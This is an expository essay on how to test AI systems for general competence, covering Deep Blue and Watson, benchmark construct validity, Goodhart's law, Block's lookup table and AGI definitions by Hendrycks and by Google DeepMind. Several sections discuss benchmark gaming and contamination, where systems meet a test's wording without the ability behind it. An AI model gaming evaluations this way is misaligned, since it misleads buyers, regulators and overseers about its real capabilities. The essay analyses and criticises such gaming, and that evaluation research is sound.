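# Testing for General Competence When Any Fixed List of Tasks Can Be Gamed

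## What a test of general competence is meant to show

A test of general competence is meant to show whether a system can handle a wide range of tasks, including tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. The systems tested are nearly always artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of the debate about them uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system with a human's breadth of ability, though exact definitions differ. Testers have to pick particular tasks, and a system may succeed at those tasks without having the breadth that the testers hoped to detect.

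The best-known case is Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match. According to IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, the machine could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Murray Campbell, who helped design it, says in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?* that IBM's scientists spent years on it and that it could only play chess.

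*Everyday competence* is the ability, which most people have, to cope with ordinary tasks in unfamiliar circumstances. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) estimates that most ten-year-olds can make coffee reliably after a little practice, and that a week of practice in various homes would prepare a child for the vast majority of kitchens. The paper gives this estimate without measuring it, but it is hard to dispute. The same child would lose to Deep Blue at chess within minutes, but could also lay the table or mention that the milk is off, whereas Deep Blue would have to be reprogrammed for any task other than chess.

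The contrast also appears outside board games. In 2011 Watson, IBM's question-answering system, beat two champions of the general-knowledge quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Adams and colleagues point out that it still wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. More importantly, moving its technology to healthcare or a call centre would have taken significant reprogramming, as well as people to score the relevant data. They liken this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. Deep Blue and Watson are *narrow solutions*, systems that succeed on particular tasks using methods that do not transfer to other tasks.

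Skill at chess is good evidence of a general ability to learn in a person but not in a machine, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through that general ability. A machine's programmers can supply the search procedure and the chess knowledge themselves, in which case the intelligence behind its play is theirs. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, told Live Science that mathematicians and programmers in the 1950s took chess for a sign of intelligence because they tended to be good at it. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what the game demands of people, including planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning, and it was natural to suppose that a machine would need all of these too.

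Accounts differ on when the field recognised this. Haigh says it was clear by the 1970s, while Chollet thinks it became obvious only after Kasparov's defeat. IBM adds that Deep Blue's architecture was later used in financial modelling and in analysing drug interactions, but engineers transferred the methods, and the machine itself never learned a second task. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" became popular partly in reaction to projects of this kind, as some researchers wanted a name for the older and broader goal.

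### How a score becomes a claim about an ability

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides the classic kind into four parts: a problem, data split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. In MNIST, a famous early example, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits. Developers train a program on images that come with the right answers, then run it on the evaluation images. The metric is the share it labels correctly. Keeping the two sets separate guards against memorisation, since a program that had only stored the training images would do badly on new ones.

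Chollet counts benchmarks among the main drivers of progress in AI, because everyone faces the same test and anyone can rerun it cheaply. Keeping test data separate from training data is harder for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, because their developers gather enormous quantities of text from many places rather than using only the training set that comes with a benchmark. That text may include test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call *contamination*.

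*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that connect a benchmark score to a claim about ability. Benchmark designers start from an abstract phenomenon, such as reasoning. They choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, and they draw a claim from the scores. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the stored one.

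Any step in the inference from a score to a general ability can fail. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they ask for more clarity when people take the result as evidence of "logical reasoning". Their example of an unrepresentative sample is an exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

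*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. A spelling test has high construct validity as a measure of spelling but very little as a measure of the ability to write a good letter. The idea comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl first formulated it in 1955 for tests of things that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the same is true of a language model's capabilities, which nobody can measure the way they would measure a person's height.

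Researchers can inspect the pattern of scores. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree to some degree (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of unrelated things (discriminant validity). Finding both is evidence that the benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, but it isn't conclusive. If the answers to all the maths tests had leaked, that alone might well make the scores agree.

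A test can be wrong in two ways. In a *false pass*, a system without the ability passes, as when a program gets full marks in arithmetic by using a stored answer key. In a *false fail*, a system with the ability fails, as when a model solves the problem but writes "eighteen" and the scoring software accepts only "18". Such format problems are plausible, since 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined require a structured answer format that can itself be difficult for models.

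A review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences suggests that many benchmark papers don't firmly establish the link between their scores and the ability they claim to measure. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because a single reviewer coded most of the papers and agreement was moderate where two reviewers read the same paper. The review may also miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

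### Goodhart's law

A test with good construct validity can lose it once people start aiming at the score. The classic statement of this problem comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who describes its origin in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted by a blog on central banking in 2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more manageable target. Each picked the measure of the money supply that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, and set a target for it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

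Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a throwaway joke. The printed source is his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities.

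People judged by a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and the measure may then stop tracking the goal. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target also want to report success, and may hold back from acting when they notice manipulation. Similarly, the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that school achievement tests can be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but lose that value when the scores become the purpose of the teaching.

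For AI, the corresponding behaviour is *gaming*, which means meeting the stated requirements of a test or definition without having the ability that its author wanted to detect. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses "benchmark gaming" more narrowly, for strategic actions to improve a specific model's place on a leaderboard, the most direct being to train the model on the benchmark's own data. But gaming in the broad sense can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Bean and colleagues observe that researchers keep working to improve on a popular benchmark, and that the techniques they develop come to suit that particular task. The score can then rise faster than the ability.

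### The designer's dilemma

General competence is hard to define precisely enough to test. If the target is "a system that can do what a capable adult can do", two honest examiners could watch the same system for a week and disagree about whether it qualifies, and neither could show the other to be wrong. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) that the goal is so poorly defined that there is no reliable way to tell when someone has reached it.

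The natural remedy is to specify the tasks, surroundings and score exactly. Adams and colleagues insist on this because a loosely specified test may yield a convincing demonstration that other researchers can neither repeat nor compare with their own work. But engineers can then build a system to fit the exact specification. This happens in a mild form on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions with precise problems and objective scoring. Chollet reports that the winning models are often too specialised for their benchmark to be useful on real-world versions of the same problem.

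The extreme case is an *over-constrained definition*, one so tied to particular tasks or methods that it describes those instead of the ability it was meant to capture. If "can run a household" is defined as "can load this model of dishwasher in under four minutes", a machine that only loads dishwashers passes. An exact definition can also fail a system that has the ability but uses it in a way the wording rules out.

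Nobody can test for a vague target, but an exact one invites systems that satisfy the wording and little else. Precision comes in degrees, however, and Adams and colleagues propose a middle course of a few dozen moderately broad tasks, in a setting drawn from a moderately broad class, such as a preschool that nobody has named in advance. They concede that this is much less well specified than a chess contest.

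### Who relies on the answer

A buyer wants a test of general competence to show how a system will do on the buyer's own work. David Rein, who evaluates AI models at the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, told Science News that passing a bar exam or medical boards offers few guarantees of expert performance in messy real conditions, though he said benchmark results are reasonable for comparing one model with another. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cites evidence that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with its commercial adoption. Better models might both rank higher and sell more, so the correlation doesn't prove that customers follow the rankings, but it does give developers a motive to care about rank.

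A prediction that AGI will arrive by some year is of little use if forecasters cannot tell afterwards whether it came true. In a 2024 interview that Scientific American quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected that he and his interviewer would "probably not agree on the month or even the year".

The definition of AGI can determine who has to follow a regulation. Some government strategies and policies refer to AGI, and Mitchell told Scientific American that differing definitions could change how those policies apply. The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all of the definitions. If a regulation meant for highly capable systems applied only to those that passed a test, a false pass could bring a much narrower product under it, and a false fail could leave a capable system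 outside it.

A bad test affects researchers longest, because benchmarks steer what they work on. In machine learning, the case for a new method depends largely on whether it beats the previous best score, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. A badly chosen test can therefore misdirect years of effort. Some of that effort may still prove useful. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Scientific American that many narrow goals, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Still, Chollet credits Newell's 1973 paper with encouraging further efforts to build a chess champion, in the hope that this would lead to a fuller theory of human thought. The field had its champion 24 years later, but by Chollet's account, building it had taught researchers little, if anything, about human cognition.

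## Why passing a finite list of tasks does not prove general competence

Chess is a single task, so one response to Deep Blue is to ask for more tasks. Suppose that a committee publishes a list of fifty, from making coffee to filling in a tax return, and announces that it will count any system that can do all fifty as generally competent. Passing would be far harder than winning at chess. It would still fall short of a proof, for a fairly simple reason:

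1. The list is finite, and developers know what is on it.
2. Somebody can build a special-purpose solver for each task, meaning a program that does that task and nothing else.
3. A router, which is a further program that recognises the task at hand and calls up the right solver, turns the fifty solvers into one system that passes.
4. That system can do nothing outside the list, so a pass does not imply general competence.

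In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) calls the trick by its usual name, the "big switch". He adds that milder versions are normal, since most systems include something their builders learned from studying the benchmark.

Let f(t) be a system's performance on task t, from 0 to 1. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines the system's generality as the expected value of f(t) when t is drawn at random from the whole range of tasks, under some probability distribution Q. A fixed test combines only the values for a chosen subset of tasks, S. If the tasks in S make up a thousandth of the probability in Q, a router with perfect solvers for S and nothing else scores 100% on the test but has a generality of 0.1%. The paper gives the example of a robot designed for handball and badminton that fails at polo. This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often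 real systems fail in this way.

The list has to be finite because examiners have limited time, but they can choose whether developers know it beforehand. If they keep the tasks secret until the day of the test, or draw them from a very large set, as Hernández-Orallo recommends, developers cannot simply work through the list in advance, and the argument is much weaker.

It is much less certain that every task has a special-purpose solver. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) lists several proposed tests, including making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story and learning to play an arbitrary video game. For each test, some AGI researchers thought it was the crux of the whole problem, and others thought narrow methods could probably game it. Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to settle this except to have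 many people try very hard for a long time.

The premise that each task can be solved by a narrow program is safest for exactly specified tasks, which are also the ones examiners can score most consistently. A narrow program could surely make coffee in one particular kitchen with one particular machine. But making coffee in any kitchen amounts to thousands of tasks, and a program that could do that would already have some breadth.

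Routing each task to a program built for it is easy if examiners set one task at a time and no two tasks look alike. In ordinary life, tasks overlap, and fifty tasks make 1,225 possible pairs. Someone making coffee while helping a child with homework, for example, has to decide which can wait. A router that could handle any combination would have much of what people mean by everyday competence, but a test that presents tasks one at a time doesn't measure this ability.

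Even if all the premises hold, they show only that passing the test leaves open whether the test-taker is generally competent. A capable person would pass too, so passing doesn't prove that the test-taker is narrow.

### Block's lookup table

Conversation is among the most open-ended tasks, yet in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the philosopher Ned Block described a special-purpose solver for it. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. In an hour-long test, a typist can produce only finitely many sequences of sentences, so a large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list every sequence in which one party's side of the conversation makes sense.

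The machine stores this list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints the second sentence of that conversation, B. The judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge types. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

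Block compares it to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, so the capacity to behave sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence. He still thinks that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

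Block was writing about intelligence, and his example applies a little differently to general competence. A complete table would satisfy someone who only wanted an hour of good conversation. The practical worry is an incomplete table that happens to contain answers to everything on the test.

By figures that Block himself discusses, his machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations for an hour-long test, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts the logic but denies that it matters in practice, because the storage needed grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Even if the universe could hold 10²⁰⁰ bits, far above the estimate of 10¹²⁰ that Shieber starts from,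 the machine could only handle conversations of about 670 bits. At roughly one bit per character of English, that is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. The calculations for his later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also account for the time signals take to cross the storage, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine a mile in radius with a more realistic storage density, the limit is under six seconds.

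Shieber's calculation rules out pure memorisation, but not the hybrid that Block also suggests, which combines a smaller store of conversations with some conversational tricks. That hybrid might do as well as most people, given how bored and distracted people would get in a long test.

Shieber's other argument shows that a finite test can support a conclusion about a very large range of questions. Suppose that examiners draw conversations at random from all possible conversations, and that a machine can respond sensibly to at most half of them. The chance that it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of the sample shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. By his formula, that chance is below one in 100 million for 300 conversations and about one in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The main problem with the committee's fifty tasks is that they are fixed and public, and that nobody drew them at random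 from the whole range of ordinary tasks, rather than that there are finitely many of them. Drawing them at random would be difficult, since no catalogue of that range exists. As Shieber points out, the storage that a memorising machine needs for a fixed set of questions grows only in proportion to their length, so fifty known questions need only fifty stored answers.

An unlimited supply of questions forces a system to generalise, though perhaps not very far. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, distinguishes memorising from knowing by whether the system must grow as the number of questions grows. A table for single-digit multiplication has 100 entries, a table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000, and no finite table covers every multiplication. The rules of long multiplication cover them all and stay the same length. A finite system that can answer an unlimited number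 of questions must therefore contain some general method. But that method may work only within one domain, as in a pocket calculator, which can do more sums than anyone could ever set it but can do only arithmetic.

### Inferring the method from the success

The same gap between performance and method affects current benchmarks. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), Roitblat describes the usual reasoning as an argument that a system with general intelligence would pass a given test, so a system that passes it must have general intelligence. This is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. In his example, we can't tell who took cookies from a jar just by knowing that they are gone.

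The WinoGrande benchmark tests common sense with ambiguous pronouns. In one example of this type, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the program has to work out who "they" are. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. A person answers using knowledge of councils and protests, but a program might get the same score just by relying on how much more often "feared" appears near "councilmen".

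Roitblat also describes a real example, which involves visual puzzles called Bongard problems. Each puzzle shows two groups of six simple drawings, and the solver has to say what the drawings in one group share that those in the other lack. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev replaced this open question with a choice between two images, after training a neural network on a million images he had built from 24 basic drawing units. The network did a passable job, but Kharagorgiev had already done the hard part himself by turning an open-ended problem into one of sorting images into known categories.

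Roitblat is right as a matter of deductive logic, but he goes too far when he says that benchmarks have no value for inferring why a system succeeded. A fever is some evidence of flu even though other things cause fevers. Passing a benchmark can likewise make general competence more probable, and how much more depends on how often systems without it would pass.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 systems take a test. 100 of them have general competence, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are narrow. If half of the narrow systems pass, the 540 systems that pass include 450 narrow ones, so the chance that a passing system is general is 90 in 540, or about 17%. If only 2% of the narrow systems pass, that adds 18 to the 90 general ones, and the chance rises to 90 in 108, or about 83%.

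The general systems are equally likely to pass in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the narrow ones pass, which examiners seldom know. The result also depends on what share of entrants are general to begin with. If only one in a hundred were, a system that passed the stricter test would still have about a 31% chance of being general.

Publishing the list makes narrow systems more likely to pass, because developers can then prepare for it. If a freight company's program for planning lorry routes unexpectedly passed the committee's test, that would be far better evidence of general competence than a pass by a program written to pass it. Adding tasks may also help less than it seems to. If the results were independent, a narrow system with a 90% chance of passing each of fifty tasks would pass them all only about 0.5% of the time. But the results are not independent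 if its developer has written a solver for every task on the list.

### Partly built general systems

The general systems in that example were finished, and nine in ten of them passed. Funders and researchers more often want to know whether an unfinished system is on the right track. Goertzel and Wigmore suspect that it may be impossible to design a good test for this.

They start from *cognitive synergy*, the hypothesis that human-level AGI depends on several components working together, such as different kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. In their deliberately simplified example, a system with all ten components has human-level AGI, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven may hardly be able to do anything. A team could therefore finish well over half the work and have almost no results to show.

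Goertzel and Wigmore then make a stronger supposition, which they call *tricky cognitive synergy*. They suppose that for any given task, some system much simpler than any six of the ten components can do it much better than those six would. If this holds, a simple narrow program will beat the partly built general system on whatever intermediate test the examiners choose, and a funder who went by the scores would back the wrong project. They take the idea seriously because a component that must cooperate with nine others needs more internal flexibility than one that works alone. They had found this in their own project, OpenCog, where fitting a process into the larger system tended to take more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

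Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, proposed in the comments under the post that examiners should also ask how a system had learned its skills. A machine that made coffee would need a history of learning simpler things first. Goertzel thought this was sensible but could still be gamed, since a developer could program in the finished skill and have the machine reveal it step by step.

Goertzel and Wigmore call these ideas conjectures and say that they have proved nothing. A team with poor results could also use the conjecture as an excuse, though Goertzel and Wigmore insist that they would welcome a good measure of progress. Later experience with language models doesn't fit the conjecture very well. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, combined five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science into a single scale, on which the weakest of 19 models scores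 0 and the strongest 100. Llama 2 70B Chat, from July 2023, scored 0, GPT-4 scored 58, GPT-4o scored 86, and o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 100. These broad systems improved in steps that ordinary tests detected, which suggests that at least one kind of broad system can be useful long before it is complete. This doesn't refute the conjecture, since a defender could say that language models are not partly built versions of what Goertzel and Wigmore had in mind.

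### When general ability is the cheapest way to pass

Whether developers build solvers or something broader will depend largely on cost. Suppose, again for illustration, that a special-purpose solver costs $1 million and a general system costs $1 billion. Solvers for all 50 tasks cost $50 million, so a developer who only wants to pass will build them. But if each task comes in 100 variants and every variant needs its own solver, the developer needs 5,000 solvers, which cost $5 billion, and the general system is cheaper. The two cost the same at 20 variants per task, or 1,000 solvers.

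This works only if the variants need separate solvers. If the developer can adapt an existing solver to each further variant for $10,000, covering all 100 variants of all fifty tasks costs just under $100 million, and the narrow approach is easily the cheaper one. Adapting a coffee-making solver to cups on a different shelf would probably be cheap, but adapting it to a kitchen with no coffee machine, where it has to improvise with a saucepan, might not be.

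*A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (2018) states that a narrow solution can be more efficient while conditions stay within a certain range, but that a general algorithm is more efficient for a system that must deal with a very large number of environments. The best reply to the finite-list argument rests on this principle. If a list is long and varied enough, general ability may be the most efficient way to pass it, in which case developers who care only about the score will end up building general ability.

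Some mathematical results support the idea that broad success requires more than a collection of tricks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that pursue goals in an environment they can fully observe, such as steering it into a desired state. It proves that any agent that stays within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of these goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which can be recovered from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that involve chance or that the agent can only partly observe, and to less general agents. Both results concern an agent's knowledge of the environment it acts in, so a robot could know one kitchen thoroughly and still fail in another. And because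 the method recovers the model from the agent's choices alone, it would seem to apply equally to a vast table, like Block's, that listed the right choice for every goal.

The empirical evidence is that single models now do well on many tests that look unrelated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, on which one operator runs every model under the same conditions. Ninety-six configurations (models at particular settings) had scores on all twelve benchmarks, which ranged from academic knowledge and scientific coding to following instructions and imitations of paid work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the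 variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its data came from the same operator, so the two results are not fully independent. In human intelligence testing, the equivalent figure is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer.

Given these results, the router does not describe today's leading models well. Watson needed reprogramming for each new line of work, whereas one language model can take all twelve of these tests. The results also suggest that a high score on a long, varied list can be strong evidence of breadth, because building separate solvers to achieve it would take a lot of work. But passing still does not prove general competence, and the correlations have other possible explanations.

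One possible reason scores on different tests correlate is that newer models do better on all of them. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the common variance by about 15 percentage points, from 74.5%. Zhu warns against treating the date effect as noise, since later models contain real improvements. Krakauer also points to overlapping training data and to companies that optimise their models for known benchmarks. A company with twice its rivals' budget could train specially for each of twelve tests and come top in all of them, and the scores would then correlate without any general ability behind them.

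It is also unclear whether the tests reflect one ability or several. Zhu found that several factors together predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark modestly better than one general factor did, but the advantage disappeared under a different family of statistical methods. Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks, but only 64% once models specialised for reasoning arrived. The 64% figure is based on only four models, so the fall may not mean much.

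The high correlations also mean that, if one factor explains most of the variation in scores across twelve benchmarks, the list is less varied than its length suggests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its result as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A thirteenth benchmark of the same sort would add little evidence of breadth. Examiners would learn more from a task on which they couldn't predict a model's result from its other twelve scores, and coping in a stranger's kitchen may well be one.

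## Definitions that list requirements, and clauses against narrow solutions

People who have to decide whether a system is generally competent usually write a list of requirements anyway, because separate examiners can each check the system against it and compare their answers. Such a definition needs a set of items, a way to score each item and a rule that turns the scores into a verdict. The rule matters as much as the items. If fifty tasks carry 2% each and the pass mark is 90%, a system can fail five completely and still pass, and its developer can choose which five.

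### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists mental abilities instead of tasks like making coffee. It informally defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult", and takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed that theory through more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory sorts human thinking into broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, each containing many narrower ones.

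The definition lists ten broad abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The table gives the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, language models that OpenAI released in 2023 and 2025.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
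| Mathematics | Solve problems in arithmetic, algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user gave earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
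| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each broad ability consists of narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning is worth ten points: two for deduction, four for induction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), one for planning and one for adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback). GPT-5 earned two of the four points for induction, none for adaptation, and full points for deduction, theory of mind and planning.

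Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and illustrate them with examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This gives some protection against stored answers, as does their advice to rephrase questions or use similar new ones in case a company has trained its model on the originals. But two graders can reach different totals for the same system. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

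In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although newer models had come out. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to score higher, especially on memory, when it ran in a *harness* (software that stores a model's notes and carries out its actions). He doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability, and guessed that even 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

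A numerical definition lets forecasters make specific predictions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, review where GPT-5 lost points and expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On one set of spatial puzzles, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. The exception is long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast.

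### Why test the components?

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer testing component abilities to testing whole jobs, such as running an office for a month, because a system can often complete a whole task by using a strength to cover for a weakness. They call this a "capability contortion". Their main example is memory. Each time developers use a language model, they can paste a project's entire history into its context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. The model then appears to remember the project. This is expensive and breaks down for work that builds up over days or weeks. When long-term storage is tested on its own, the model scores zero, a weakness the workaround hides.

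Testing components therefore removes one type of false pass but makes another easier. The narrower a test is, the easier it is to write a solver for it. A program that reverses a list of numbers, for example, takes one line. The framework protects against this with many varied tests and with graders who replace the examples with new ones.

A more basic objection is that the borders of the list are human-centred and somewhat arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an external search tool as a workaround that masks poor recall. But GPT-5 took their tests in a mode that lets it reason at length before answering, and one could equally describe that as using fluency in language to make up for weak logic. They complain that long context windows are inefficient and require a lot of computation, but the same is true of much else about how language models work. Suppose a system kept flawless notes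 for ten years and consulted them whenever it needed to. Its colleagues might never notice that it had no human-like memory, but it could still lose most of the ten points for storage, which would be a false fail.

The objection is strong against the claim that a score of 100% marks the border of AGI, because a system built differently from a human mind could have general competence and never reach that score. The objection is weaker against using the framework as a diagnosis. An engineer who finds that a model scores zero on storage has learned something useful, whether or not storage belongs in the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their equal weights are one reasonable choice among many, and that their examples are specific to English.

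### Averages that hide a zero

Adding up the scores brings back part of the problem that the component tests were supposed to solve, because a high total can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for memory storage would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

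Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the sum instead, using a family of averages that penalise weak spots more and more heavily. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. Fourati's measure is the average across the whole range from harmonic to arithmetic. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point above the total in the table.)

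The exact figures deserve some caution because they depend on how one treats a zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, however high the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31%. Fourati also says that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but percentages on such different tests have no common scale, and the match could easily be a coincidence.

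A simpler rule would require a minimum score on every ability. This would stop a developer from ignoring a whole domain, but it would also fail some people who are clearly generally competent. For example, a blind lawyer who runs a household and a practice would score close to zero on visual processing.

### Human baselines and a list with no end

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind drew up a different list from much the same science. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The earlier list has no separate headings for attention and metacognition. It has one for speed,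 which Burnell and colleagues don't count as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The two expert teams chose different sets of ten, which lends some support to the complaint that the borders are arbitrary.

Their protocol has three stages:

1. Examiners test the system on a broad range of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and they should be *held out*, meaning that developers don't see them before the test. An independent third party audits both the tasks and the results.
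2. A large sample of adults, representative of the population and with at least an upper secondary education, does the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools.
3. The examiners work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile with ten entries and no total.

The second stage fills a gap, because graders have to interpret "a well-educated adult", whereas a sample of several hundred people gives a distribution of scores. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that beats the median person on all ten faculties, and say that it would probably perform well in many real situations. But half of the human sample falls below the median on each faculty, so at most half could beat it on all ten, and the true share would be much smaller unless the same people were good at everything. Beating every median is a fine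 description of a strong system, but as a pass mark for general competence it would fail most competent adults.

Burnell and colleagues also make the opposite choice from Hendrycks and colleagues about tools, because they want to evaluate the whole system, including whatever is built into it. They admit that if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its ability to search.

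So far the framework is mostly a plan. Its three example profiles describe hypothetical systems, and many of the tests it relies on did not exist when it was published. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where they thought tests were scarcest. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on practical tasks.

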